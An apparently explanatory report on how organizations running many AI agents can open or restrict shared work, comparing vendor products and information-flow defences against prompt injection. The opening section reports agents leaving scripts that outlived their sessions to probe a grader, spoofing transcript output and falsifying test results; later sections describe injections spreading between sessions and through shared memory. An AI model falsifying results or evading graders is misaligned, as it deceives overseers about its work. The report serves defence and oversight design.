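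Agents in that test normally couldn't learn how the grader worked, because they stopped running once they submitted their answers. Some agents got around this by leaving scripts that would post to the message board when the grader checked their answers. One script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader, and later agents used this to write more precise scripts. An agent working alone could not have benefited from its own script.

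The agents also shared ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or show a result that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". At least three agents seem to have falsified results on their own, but few others copied them until one agent posted a ready-made version on the board. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified results. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

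This is good evidence that agents in contact with each other can learn to mislead an automated grader, but much weaker evidence about human supervision. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed altering their transcripts were always trying to fool the grader rather than people, and they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Many of them also had impossible tasks. It is still conjecture that agents with ordinary tasks would study how people review other agents and then make their own logs look better.

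The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a related prediction, which is also conjecture. If training rewards agents for their individual contributions and they can see each other's code changes, they may disguise their work so others can't take credit for it.

A closed default would not remove agents' incentive to send coded messages. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can itself push agents toward such messages if it conflicts with their goals. Rewording messages before delivery blocks many of these codes, but not all. Reid and colleagues also advise developers not to train on agents' messages or safety monitors' scores. OpenAI plans to use reward models to discourage misaligned behavior during training. To follow this advice, it would have to keep those reward models separate from the monitors that look for misconduct.

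An organization can also protect its records without hiding agents' work from their peers. Some of the July agents edited logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so the edits didn't change what investigators read. Supervisors can likewise keep alert thresholds, planted errors and other agents' review results out of the shared workspace, since most agents don't need them to do their jobs.

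## What do organizations that run agents do now?

Organizations that buy agent products get the vendor's defaults for what agents can see, and many will probably keep them. In most of the products that Anthropic, OpenAI, Asana and Microsoft now sell, agents share some of their work, typically tasks, messages or notes, but not the rest of their context. The products differ most in how widely an agent's notes are shared and whose permissions the agent uses.

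### The defaults in current products

Claude Code has two ways for agents to communicate. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, in which a lead agent starts several teammates for one project. Cross-session messaging connects separate sessions that one person is already running. Anthropic also sells Claude Tag, an agent that people call by writing @Claude in Slack, a workplace chat service.

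OpenAI's dots are personal assistants that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate kind of agent that a whole team shares. Asana calls its agents "AI Teammates", and employees assign tasks to them as they would to a colleague. Microsoft's Agent 365 is for staff who keep track of agents from many vendors, so its row in the table describes what overseers can see.

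| Product | What an agent can read of another's work | What it can write to another | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams (off by default) | Shared task list, messages sent to it, project files | Messages, tasks, project files | The lead's permission mode, unless the user changes it |
| Claude Code cross-session messaging (on by default) | Messages from the same person's other sessions | Messages | The receiving session's |
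| Claude Tag in Slack channels | Notes and past sessions from the same channel, plus workspace notes | Channel notes and, from public channels, workspace notes | Service accounts that administrators set up |
| OpenAI's personal dots | Anything other agents have left in the apps its owner connects | Changes in those apps | What the owner allows, within the workspace's settings |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Anything other agents have left in the files and apps its builder connects | Changes in those apps, with human approval by default | The workspace's app settings and each source system's own permissions |
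| Asana's AI Teammates | Tasks, comments and projects open to both the agent and the person who triggered it | Tasks and comments | The agent's, capped by those of the person who triggered it |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Staff see each agent's owner and tools and, on some platforms, its activity | Staff can revoke an agent's access | Each agent's own identity |

Several of these arrangements are only a few months old. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced cross-session messaging, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed on September 29. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default on ChatGPT Enterprise on November 18, unless an administrator opts out. That default doesn't determine what employees' agents can read of each other's work. If two employees connect their dots to the same shared drive, each dot could read documents the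 other wrote there.

Asana's arrangement seems more settled, since the structure its product chief described to Anthropic in September was much the same as the one the company had set out in March. Microsoft is still extending Agent 365. In November it began giving agents from more vendors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, their own identities in its system, and it expects to finish in December (Microsoft, 2026).

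### A lead agent and its helpers

In the simplest pattern, a lead agent gives each helper a task and the helpers report back. Claude Code's subagents mostly work this way, although those that Claude has named can also message each other. Anthropic recommends subagents for jobs where only the result matters. Subagents use fewer tokens than a full team because the lead receives a summary of each result.

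The lead agent has more information than any of its helpers, but it doesn't see everything they do. If a helper tries three fixes and reports only the one that worked, the lead can't warn the next helper about the two that failed.

In *Claude Code Swarms*, the software engineer Osmani argues that agents reason better when each has a narrow task and little else in its context. A testing agent then does not need to read a three-hour planning discussion, and its check is independent of the agents that did the planning. Osmani adds that this works only if someone has defined the tasks well.

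In the experiments with agent forums, teams whose workers reported only to a manager did worse than teams that shared a forum. In those tasks, agents benefited from knowing what others had tried. A security reviewer, by contrast, may do better without first reading the author's reasons for thinking the code is safe.

### A team with common tasks and messages

Agents in a Claude Code agent team share a task list, where they can see which tasks are free and claim one, and they can message any teammate by name. Each teammate starts with the project's standing instructions, its tools and a prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation. When a teammate finishes, Claude Code automatically sends its final answer to the lead, but not to the rest of the team. The user can open any teammate's transcript, and so can easily see much more of the agents' work than the agents can see of each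 other's.

The task list can fall behind the work, as the shared plan did in the Fermat project. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as finished, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Anthropic suggests giving each teammate different files to edit and starting with three to five teammates, far fewer than the 1,000 agents in its own proof run.

Anthropic also recommends teams for debugging, in which about five agents each test a different theory of the bug's cause and try to disprove the others'. It expects that the surviving theory is much more likely to be right, but gives no measurements. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' tests, copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. However, those agents weren't told to try to disprove each other's answers, and a debugging team can check its theories by running the program.

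Agent teams are experimental, so a user has to switch them on. After that, a team can form without anyone asking for one, because Claude sometimes names its subagents so that it can message them later, and a named subagent normally starts as a teammate.

Claude Code limits what a message from one agent to another can do. The message can't approve a permission request, and Claude Code tells the receiving agent that it came from another Claude session, not from the user. In "auto mode", which became the default permission mode in August, a classifier also reviews messages before delivery. Anthropic instructs Claude never to ask another session for something that its own session has blocked. An instruction alone is weak protection against a confused deputy, but the receiving session also applies its own permission rules to anything requested in the message.

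These controls are weaker when both sessions skip permission prompts. If only the receiving session skips them, Claude Code by default holds the message until the user approves it. If both do, Claude Code delivers the message immediately. The sender gains no new powers, but a prompt injection could pass between the two least supervised sessions without a person approving anything.

Asana applies the team pattern to a whole company. Its *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026) describes AI Teammates that use the same tasks, projects and comments as employees. Some tasks are open to everyone in the organization, including every AI Teammate, while others require membership. An agent that receives a task also gets that task's project, related goals and prerequisite tasks, and can search more widely. Of the products in the table, this is probably the closest to an open default for finished work, though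 not for memory. A person can see an agent's memory only if they can view the task during which the agent saved it.

### Memory across an organization

Claude Tag comes close to having a memory for the whole organization. It runs each conversation thread in a separate sandbox, so findings pass between threads mainly through saved notes. Besides notes specific to each channel, it has workspace notes for information that applies more widely. Anthropic says Claude reads the workspace notes in every channel of that Slack workspace, including private ones.

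Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* says there is "no organization-wide memory", because a company can have several Slack workspaces and notes don't pass between them. This limit hardly matters for a company with only one workspace.

Claude Tag used to share more. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, it automatically made everything it remembered from public channels available across the workspace. By November, notes about one channel stayed in that channel, and only workspace notes were shared across channels. If the 60-agent company had a public channel for each of its ten teams, a note about the software team's work would once have been available in all ten channels and would now normally stay in the software team's. But Claude often decides what to save, so the narrower default still depends on a model sorting notes correctly. Even the best model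 in Microsoft's AIM test sometimes failed to do that.

Private channels follow rules much like Bell and LaPadula's. When Claude works in a private channel, it can read workspace notes but can save only to that channel's own notes. It doesn't read those notes when working elsewhere. If the personnel team discusses Dana's leave in a private channel, Claude's notes about it stay there.

This protects secrets but not accuracy. Claude can add a workspace note from any public channel, so a mistake or a planted instruction could spread from there to the payroll team's private channel. Biba's strict policy would forbid payroll from reading such a note. Because Claude reads these notes everywhere in the workspace, they resemble the standing instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues found so effective at spreading ideas.

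Even after a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes that Claude saved from it stay shared until an Owner, the most senior kind of administrator, deletes them.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

Claude Tag and Asana combine permissions in opposite ways. In a Slack channel, Claude has everything that administrators have granted to all of Slack (*S*), to that workspace (*W*) and to that channel (*C*):

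access = *S* ∪ *W* ∪ *C*

An Asana agent has only what both the agent (*A*) and the person who triggered it (*P*) may see:

access = *A* ∩ *P*

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for Dana's salary. In Asana, the agent can't look it up, even if the agent normally works for personnel, because the manager isn't allowed to see it. In Claude Tag, the answer depends on where the manager asks. If administrators have connected the salary system only to the private personnel channel, Claude can't reach it from the sales channel. But if someone adds the manager to the personnel channel, Claude can answer there, because it has the same access in that channel whoever asks.

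Anthropic argues that its approach makes Claude predictable and leaves a clean record, since each action appears under a service account instead of the account of the employee who asked for it. The drawback is that people can sometimes get access just by joining a channel. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private ones. Administrators can also grant access to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then move it into or out of that group.

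Asana's rule keeps people from borrowing an agent's access, but it doesn't control who reads the result. A personnel manager could properly trigger an agent that reads salary files, and the agent could then write a salary in a task that the whole company can see. Asana requires agents to get a person's approval before any privacy-sensitive action, which should catch some of these cases if the software or the agent recognizes them as sensitive.

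Claude Tag has recently loosened its restrictions on using personal accounts in shared channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argued that a shared channel could never expose someone's private documents, because no personal credentials were involved. In July, tools that people had connected to their own accounts still could not be used in channels. By September, Anthropic was letting a limited number of organizations use them there. Claude now asks before it uses someone's own tools for a task they set, and sometimes has that person review the result before posting it. Requests from other people in the thread still run with the channel's access, but those people can read what Claude posts.

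OpenAI's workspace agents can include connections that their users share. Administrators decide who may publish such agents. By default, a person must approve any action that changes data, but the agent's author can change this setting.

### The arguments, and who is selling what

The vendors that favor openness say agents work better with more context. Anthropic says that agents with access to meeting decisions don't propose projects the company has already dropped, and that agents can suggest designs that worked for other teams. It also warns that without clear roles, people run "fleets of personal AIs" that duplicate each other's work. It gives the example of business metrics, which one shared agent can compute once so that everyone sees the same numbers. Anthropic calls the advantage of shared context "too stark to ignore", but gives no comparison to show how large it is. It also has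 a commercial interest in openness, because it sells Claude Tag, which is more useful the more a company lets it read.

Asana's main argument is accountability. If an agent acts in a private thread, its owner's colleagues may not know what it did or why. Asana therefore puts the results in shared tasks and keeps a log of every action. This argument mostly supports letting overseers see agents' work, rather than letting agents read each other's work. Asana also sells both the agents and the task system they work in.

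The case for tighter limits rests on least privilege and on segmentation, which means dividing systems so that a fault in one part can't easily spread to the others. Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government applies both ideas in its advice on separate contexts and credentials.

Vendors accept part of this case in their settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag is off by default in any channel that includes a guest. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* explains how owners and administrators can turn off AI in a particular channel. Both settings leave most channels open to AI and restrict it only in exceptional cases.

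Microsoft also argues that overseers should be able to see agents. It says a company can't trust agents it can't see, and offers IT, security and business leaders a common view of them. Microsoft sells Agent 365, so it gains if companies decide they need a central registry.

Shared memory can also tie a company to its vendor. *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, points out that a company may struggle to switch if it can't move its agents' memory to another model. The newsletter notes that in June 2026 Anthropic said a US government directive required it to suspend access to two of its models for all customers. Anthropic recommends keeping longer playbooks in a repository that Claude can read, and a company that does this can at least use those documents with other models.

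### More than people or agents can use

Open channels can produce more than anyone can usefully read, and Anthropic treats human attention as scarce even when arguing for working in public. An engineering leader there taught agents to save up their questions, repeat the background a person would need, and limit how many things each person saw at once. Some employees have an agent whose only job is to choose what people should see. Others limit how much work agents do in a day, partly so people can keep up with reviewing it.

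A filtering agent saves time, but if it leaves out a warning, the person relying on it may never find out. The company still needs another way to check what the agent drops, such as having someone read a sample of it.

Permission requests can also pile up. In Claude Code's agent teams, every teammate's requests appear in the lead's session, and Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance to reduce interruptions. That is sensible for running tests, but nobody will review the pre-approved operations when they happen.

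Agents have a similar problem with shared notes. Anthropic advises keeping Claude Tag's saved instructions short because long entries "crowd out everything else". It recommends storing stable facts instead of a running log, and having Claude review its notes regularly, perhaps weekly, to remove outdated ones. Claude can also read transcripts of earlier sessions in a channel, but it can't search their full text, so someone has to suggest a date or topic. Even if a company keeps every past session open, Claude may rarely use most of them.

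### What the adoption figures measure

Microsoft says organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May 2026. This shows that companies are using central inventories on a large scale, but not how many companies use them or how complete their lists are. A company could register its official agents and miss those that employees run on their own computers, though Microsoft is now adding tools to find these. The total also doesn't show how many agents have narrow permissions, or how many have logs of their exchanges with other agents.

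According to Asana, a 2026 report by Camunda, which sells software for coordinating automated work, found that only 11% of uses of AI agents had reached production. Asana also says a study by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found half of all AI projects stuck at the concept or pilot stage. It reports that trust was the top barrier in both studies but doesn't give their sample sizes. Camunda and Dynatrace both sell products that could help with the problem.

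None of these figures shows what share of organizations inventory all their agents, limit what each can read, or log what passes between them. A useful survey would also have to count agents that interact only through shared documents and code, as they did at the companies Reid and colleagues consulted.

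## How can an organization open some work and close the rest?

An organization can let agents see that a piece of work exists without letting them open it, or let them read it without letting them change it. It can also attach rules to the information and have a program check those rules whenever an agent tries to use the information. These arrangements keep part of the benefit of open work, but they take effort to set up, and each makes some legitimate tasks slower or impossible.

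### Showing that work exists

An organization can let every agent search an index of who is working on what, but require agents to request the contents. In the company with 60 agents, an entry might give the team, the date and a one-line description. A software agent that finds "support team: fix for failed logins" can request the fix, much as officials would have requested details under the 9/11 Commission's plan.

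The index makes bulk reading harder because agents have to request items one at a time, and each request leaves a record. But requests cause delays, and someone has to answer them or set a rule for answering them. A title such as "Advertisement for Omar's replacement" can also reveal Omar's dismissal before anyone opens the file. The personnel team would need vaguer titles, which would make its work harder to find.

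Alternatively, teams can publish finished work and keep their drafts and logs private. Reid and colleagues suggest marking which shared files someone has verified and which an agent merely generated. They think a record of who created each file, and on what evidence, would have helped the AI Village agents tell Sonnet's empty file from a real contact list. But keeping drafts and logs private also hides failed attempts, which were much of the useful material agents posted on the research forums. A team can avoid this by publishing a short list of what didn't work.

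A company can also let many agents read a store that only a few can change. This lowers *R*, the number of other agents that one faulty agent makes faulty, because a faulty reader can't add its mistakes to the store. It doesn't protect secrets. It also prevents a reader that spots an error from correcting it, so the company needs a way for agents to propose corrections. Microsoft's AIM memory has no such limit, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that any user can add false information to its public memories.

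Companies will often have to set these permissions themselves. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that frameworks for shared memory leave basic questions open, such as whether an agent with access can write as well as read, and whether access covers a whole document or only part of it.

### Handoffs with fixed fields

A structured handoff is a form that one agent fills in for another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that sorts insurance claims passes on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents instead of a paragraph about the claim. A conventional program can then check that nothing is missing.

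The paper's second example is a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The agent treats the traveler as an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the departure airport and cabin class fields would have been empty, and the agent would have asked about them before booking.

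Forms also reduce leaks. If the personnel team's leave form has fields only for the employee's name, the dates and the cover needed, there is no obvious place for Dana's diagnosis. Adding an "other notes" field would bring back much of the risk.

The designer of a form, like the writer of a summary, can't foresee everything readers will need. Forms therefore suit routine work, such as claims and bookings, better than research, where the most useful fact may not fit any field.

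Sometimes an agent has to handle private data that it doesn't need to read. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent placeholders instead. A payroll agent could write "send payslip 17 to employee 17", and a separate program would check the permission and insert the real document and address. This prevents the agent from leaking the salary, but also from noticing errors in it, such as an extra zero.

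### Memory entries that carry their own rules

An agent that finds an old note in a shared memory may not know whether the note is still true, who was meant to use it, or whether it is a suggestion or an order. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, propose describing each stored item in six ways:

- Authority: what permits it to influence an action.
- Scope: who may use it, for which tasks and for how long.
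- Mutability: whether anyone can revise or replace it.
- Provenance: where it came from and how it has changed.
- Recoverability: whether the organization can undo its effects.
- Actionability: whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a command.

An organization might open a note about a supplier's discount to the purchasing team until June and let agents use it only as evidence. An agent could then mention the discount in a comparison but not place an order because of it. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving such items than to governing them or undoing their effects.

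*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests a working service of this kind called MemClaw. Each entry records its writer, scope, time and source. When an agent searches, the service finds relevant entries, filters out those the agent isn't allowed to see, deals with outdated versions and adds the source of each result.

The record of sources worked best. The service correctly traced all 50 chains of four linked notes back to their writers. Agents found a new fact from their own group in 117 of 120 tests, while agents from other groups found none of these facts in 80 tests.

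Other tests of the access rules went worse. An agent that was not supposed to read other groups' entries could open one if it had the entry's ID, because the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 attempts to open such entries in a later test failed. In 72 of 164 cases in a separate test, searches returned secrets that the agent had no right to see. Those searches ran under a key with access to the customer's whole memory and used the agent's group only as a filter. A company that buys such a service should test every way of reaching an entry, because a rule that works for one may be missing from another.

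The service also blocked some corrections. In all 90 cases where it accepted two contradictory facts, it marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of 400 entries as duplicates before comparing them for contradictions. "The service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" are almost identical to a duplicate filter. Some rejections happened because the test sentences were too alike, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

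With these checks, a typical write took 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds under load. Margalit and colleagues tested their own product in one customer account, without comparing it to an ordinary shared memory. Their study is good evidence of where such a system can fail, but it doesn't show whether agents do better work with it.

### Access that ends with the task

An organization can give an agent access for one task and remove it when the task ends. Suppose a payroll agent handles 200 queries a year, and each requires three files that no other query uses. If the agent keeps every permission, by the end of the year it can open 600 files, and so can an attacker who takes control of it. Removing access after each query limits both to three files at a time.

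Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and putting time limits on agents so that forgotten ones stop running. They also want a change in permissions to interrupt running tasks. The main drawback is that a slow task can lose access before it finishes. The company also has to clear the agent's notes separately.

### Tracking information as agents use it

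Information-flow control limits what an agent can do with information after reading it. It combines secrecy rules like Bell and LaPadula's with integrity rules like Biba's. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a Microsoft system that works this way. For a purchasing agent that reads the company's budget and a report on suppliers, the steps would be:

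1. The company labels both documents. Only the purchasing and finance teams may read the budget, and its source is trusted. Everyone in the company may read the supplier report, but it is untrusted because it contains text from the web.
2. The agent writes an order note based on both. The note inherits the stricter label in each respect, so only purchasing and finance may read it, and it is untrusted.
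3. The agent tries to use a tool. A conventional program compares the labels with the rules for that tool. It won't let the agent email the note to the supplier, who may not read the budget. It also won't let the agent place the order, because untrusted text could have influenced that decision.
4. The program blocks the action or asks a person to approve it.

For secrecy, the rule is that the readers of a combined document are the people allowed to read all of its parts:

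readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The program doesn't have to recognize an attack, so a cleverly worded prompt injection has no advantage over a crude one.

But an agent that reads one untrusted web page can no longer do anything important, the same problem that Biba's low-water mark policy has. Fides therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. The main model gets only a name, such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool. A second model, with no tools, can read the email and summarize it or answer questions about it. If the main model's next step depends on whether the email contains a meeting request, Fides can limit the answer to yes or no. A prompt injection could make that answer wrong, but it couldn't pass new instructions to the main model through a yes or no.

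CaMeL, another system from 2025, is stricter than Fides. A model writes the whole plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each piece of data came from. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. Fides can open a hidden text, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards.

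### What these checks stop and what they block

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides with its label checks turned off. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. Hiding text from the main model mostly helps the agent complete more tasks with the checks on, as measured by the share of tasks completed in runs without attacks.

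| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides did badly on travel tasks partly because GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden text. With OpenAI's o1, then a stronger model, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models would probably lose less. According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic defenses such as Fides and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30%.

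Tasks are hardest when the next step depends on a document's contents. An agent can summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague using the same steps whatever the emails contain. It can't plan the steps for "do everything on my to-do list" before reading the list. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks were of this harder kind, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Some banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what a prompt injection is meant to make an agent do.

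Planning ahead is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The adapted system's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

A system can score perfectly on AgentDojo and still be vulnerable. Fides tracks direct flows of information, but an observer might still learn something from which tools an agent uses. Instructions injected into an email can also make the second model write an empty or misleading summary.

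*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well such systems trace information that reaches an action indirectly or after a delay. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, Fides scored 0.522 and NeuroTaint, which the paper introduced, scored 0.928. NeuroTaint's developers also built the test. NeuroTaint examines records afterwards, so it can't block an action.

### When every document becomes restricted

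In a team of agents, restrictive labels spread. If one agent reads a secret and then writes to a second, the second agent's later work inherits the secret's label, and so does the work of anyone it writes to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can eventually carry every label, which makes the labels useless.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem without language models. Between 5 and 20 agents completed tasks that each required 20 tool calls, some of them sensitive. Labels spread further when agents had to pass information through others. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls restricted was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents were linked directly, because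 the coordinator picked up the labels of everything it passed on.

The simulated agents passed on only what a task required, so this does not mean that agents should read everything. Direct links also give the company more to monitor, since connecting all 60 agents to each other would take 1,770 two-way links.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents kept more of the other agents' work unrestricted. But Gregory and colleagues found that even the best layout could not stop labels from spreading, so at some point a person or a rule has to relax them.

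Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of Fides that can ask a person to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals to get through the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 36.8 for Fides, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The risk is that a person who vouches for an email containing a prompt injection has approved whatever the injection leads the agent to do.

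Prudentia doesn't let people lift secrecy labels in the same way. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it, so a person has to approve each one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that some trust decisions could be automatic, such as giving less restrictive labels to code changes signed by a known maintainer.

### Choosing by type of item

A company can decide what to open by comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm. It should open an item if

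*q* × *b* > *r* × *h*

Here *q* is the chance that an agent benefits from the item without having known to ask for it, *b* is the value of that benefit, *r* is the chance that opening the item leads to a harmful exposure, and *h* is the size of the harm.

As an invented example, suppose *q* is 0.02, *b* is $50 and *r* is 0.0001. Opening an item is then worth $1 on average. If exposing a design note would cost $1,000, the expected harm is $0.10, so the company should open it. If exposing a customer file would cost $100,000, the expected harm is $10, so the company should keep it closed.

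The estimates don't have to be very accurate, though. The design note should stay open unless *r* is more than ten times as high as the company thinks, and the customer file should stay closed unless *r* is less than a tenth as high. Accuracy matters more for items in between.

The two probabilities are the hardest to estimate. A closed default leaves no record of missed benefits, so the company can't calculate *q* from past data. It could open a random sample of harmless items for a month and count how often other teams' agents make good use of them. Measuring *r* is harder still because harmful exposures are so rare. Even if the company opened 30,000 similar items without a harmful exposure, it could be only about 95% confident that *r* was below 0.0001. A new kind of attack could then invalidate that estimate.

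The rule also applies to each item separately, so it would miss the three harmless records that together reveal Omar's dismissal. It doesn't account for the risk that one compromised agent could expose thousands of files at once, which might ruin a company even if the average loss looked acceptable. The law overrides the rule, so sick notes stay closed however useful they might be.

If removing the names and account numbers from a customer file reduces *h* to $1,000, the company can open that version even if the full file stays closed. An index entry for a closed file can also provide much of the benefit, because an agent that sees the entry knows what to ask for.

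### Arrangements for the sixty agents

The company could combine these designs as follows.

| Type of work | What other teams' agents can do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Task index | Read it | Personnel, payroll and legal use neutral titles |
| Finished designs, test results and lists of failed approaches | Read them | Only the team that owns them can change them |
| Drafts and logs | See that they exist and ask for them | Access ends with the task |
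| Company-wide instructions | Read them | A person approves every change |
| Research from the web | Read it | An untrusted label that stops it from triggering payments |
| Customer, salary and health records | Receive only the fields a task needs | Fixed forms and labels that limit the readers |
| Passwords and access keys | Nothing | Separate credentials for each agent |

When the sales manager asks who can cover for Dana, the agent finds an entry for leave cover in the index and sends the personnel team a form. The reply gives the dates of Dana's absence but not the reason. When the research agent saves a report containing a planted recommendation, the purchasing agent can still read it and compare prices, but a person has to check the supplier before the agent can place an order.

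These arrangements would not catch every problem. If a finance agent reads only trusted files but makes up an exchange rate, its report will still carry a trusted label, and other teams will be able to use it. The company would need another agent or a program to check the rate against an outside source.

The company can also introduce these controls in stages. An index, forms and read-only stores use fairly ordinary software. Information-flow control takes more work because someone has to label the data and write rules for each tool, so the company could apply it first to the few agents that can make payments or send email to outsiders.
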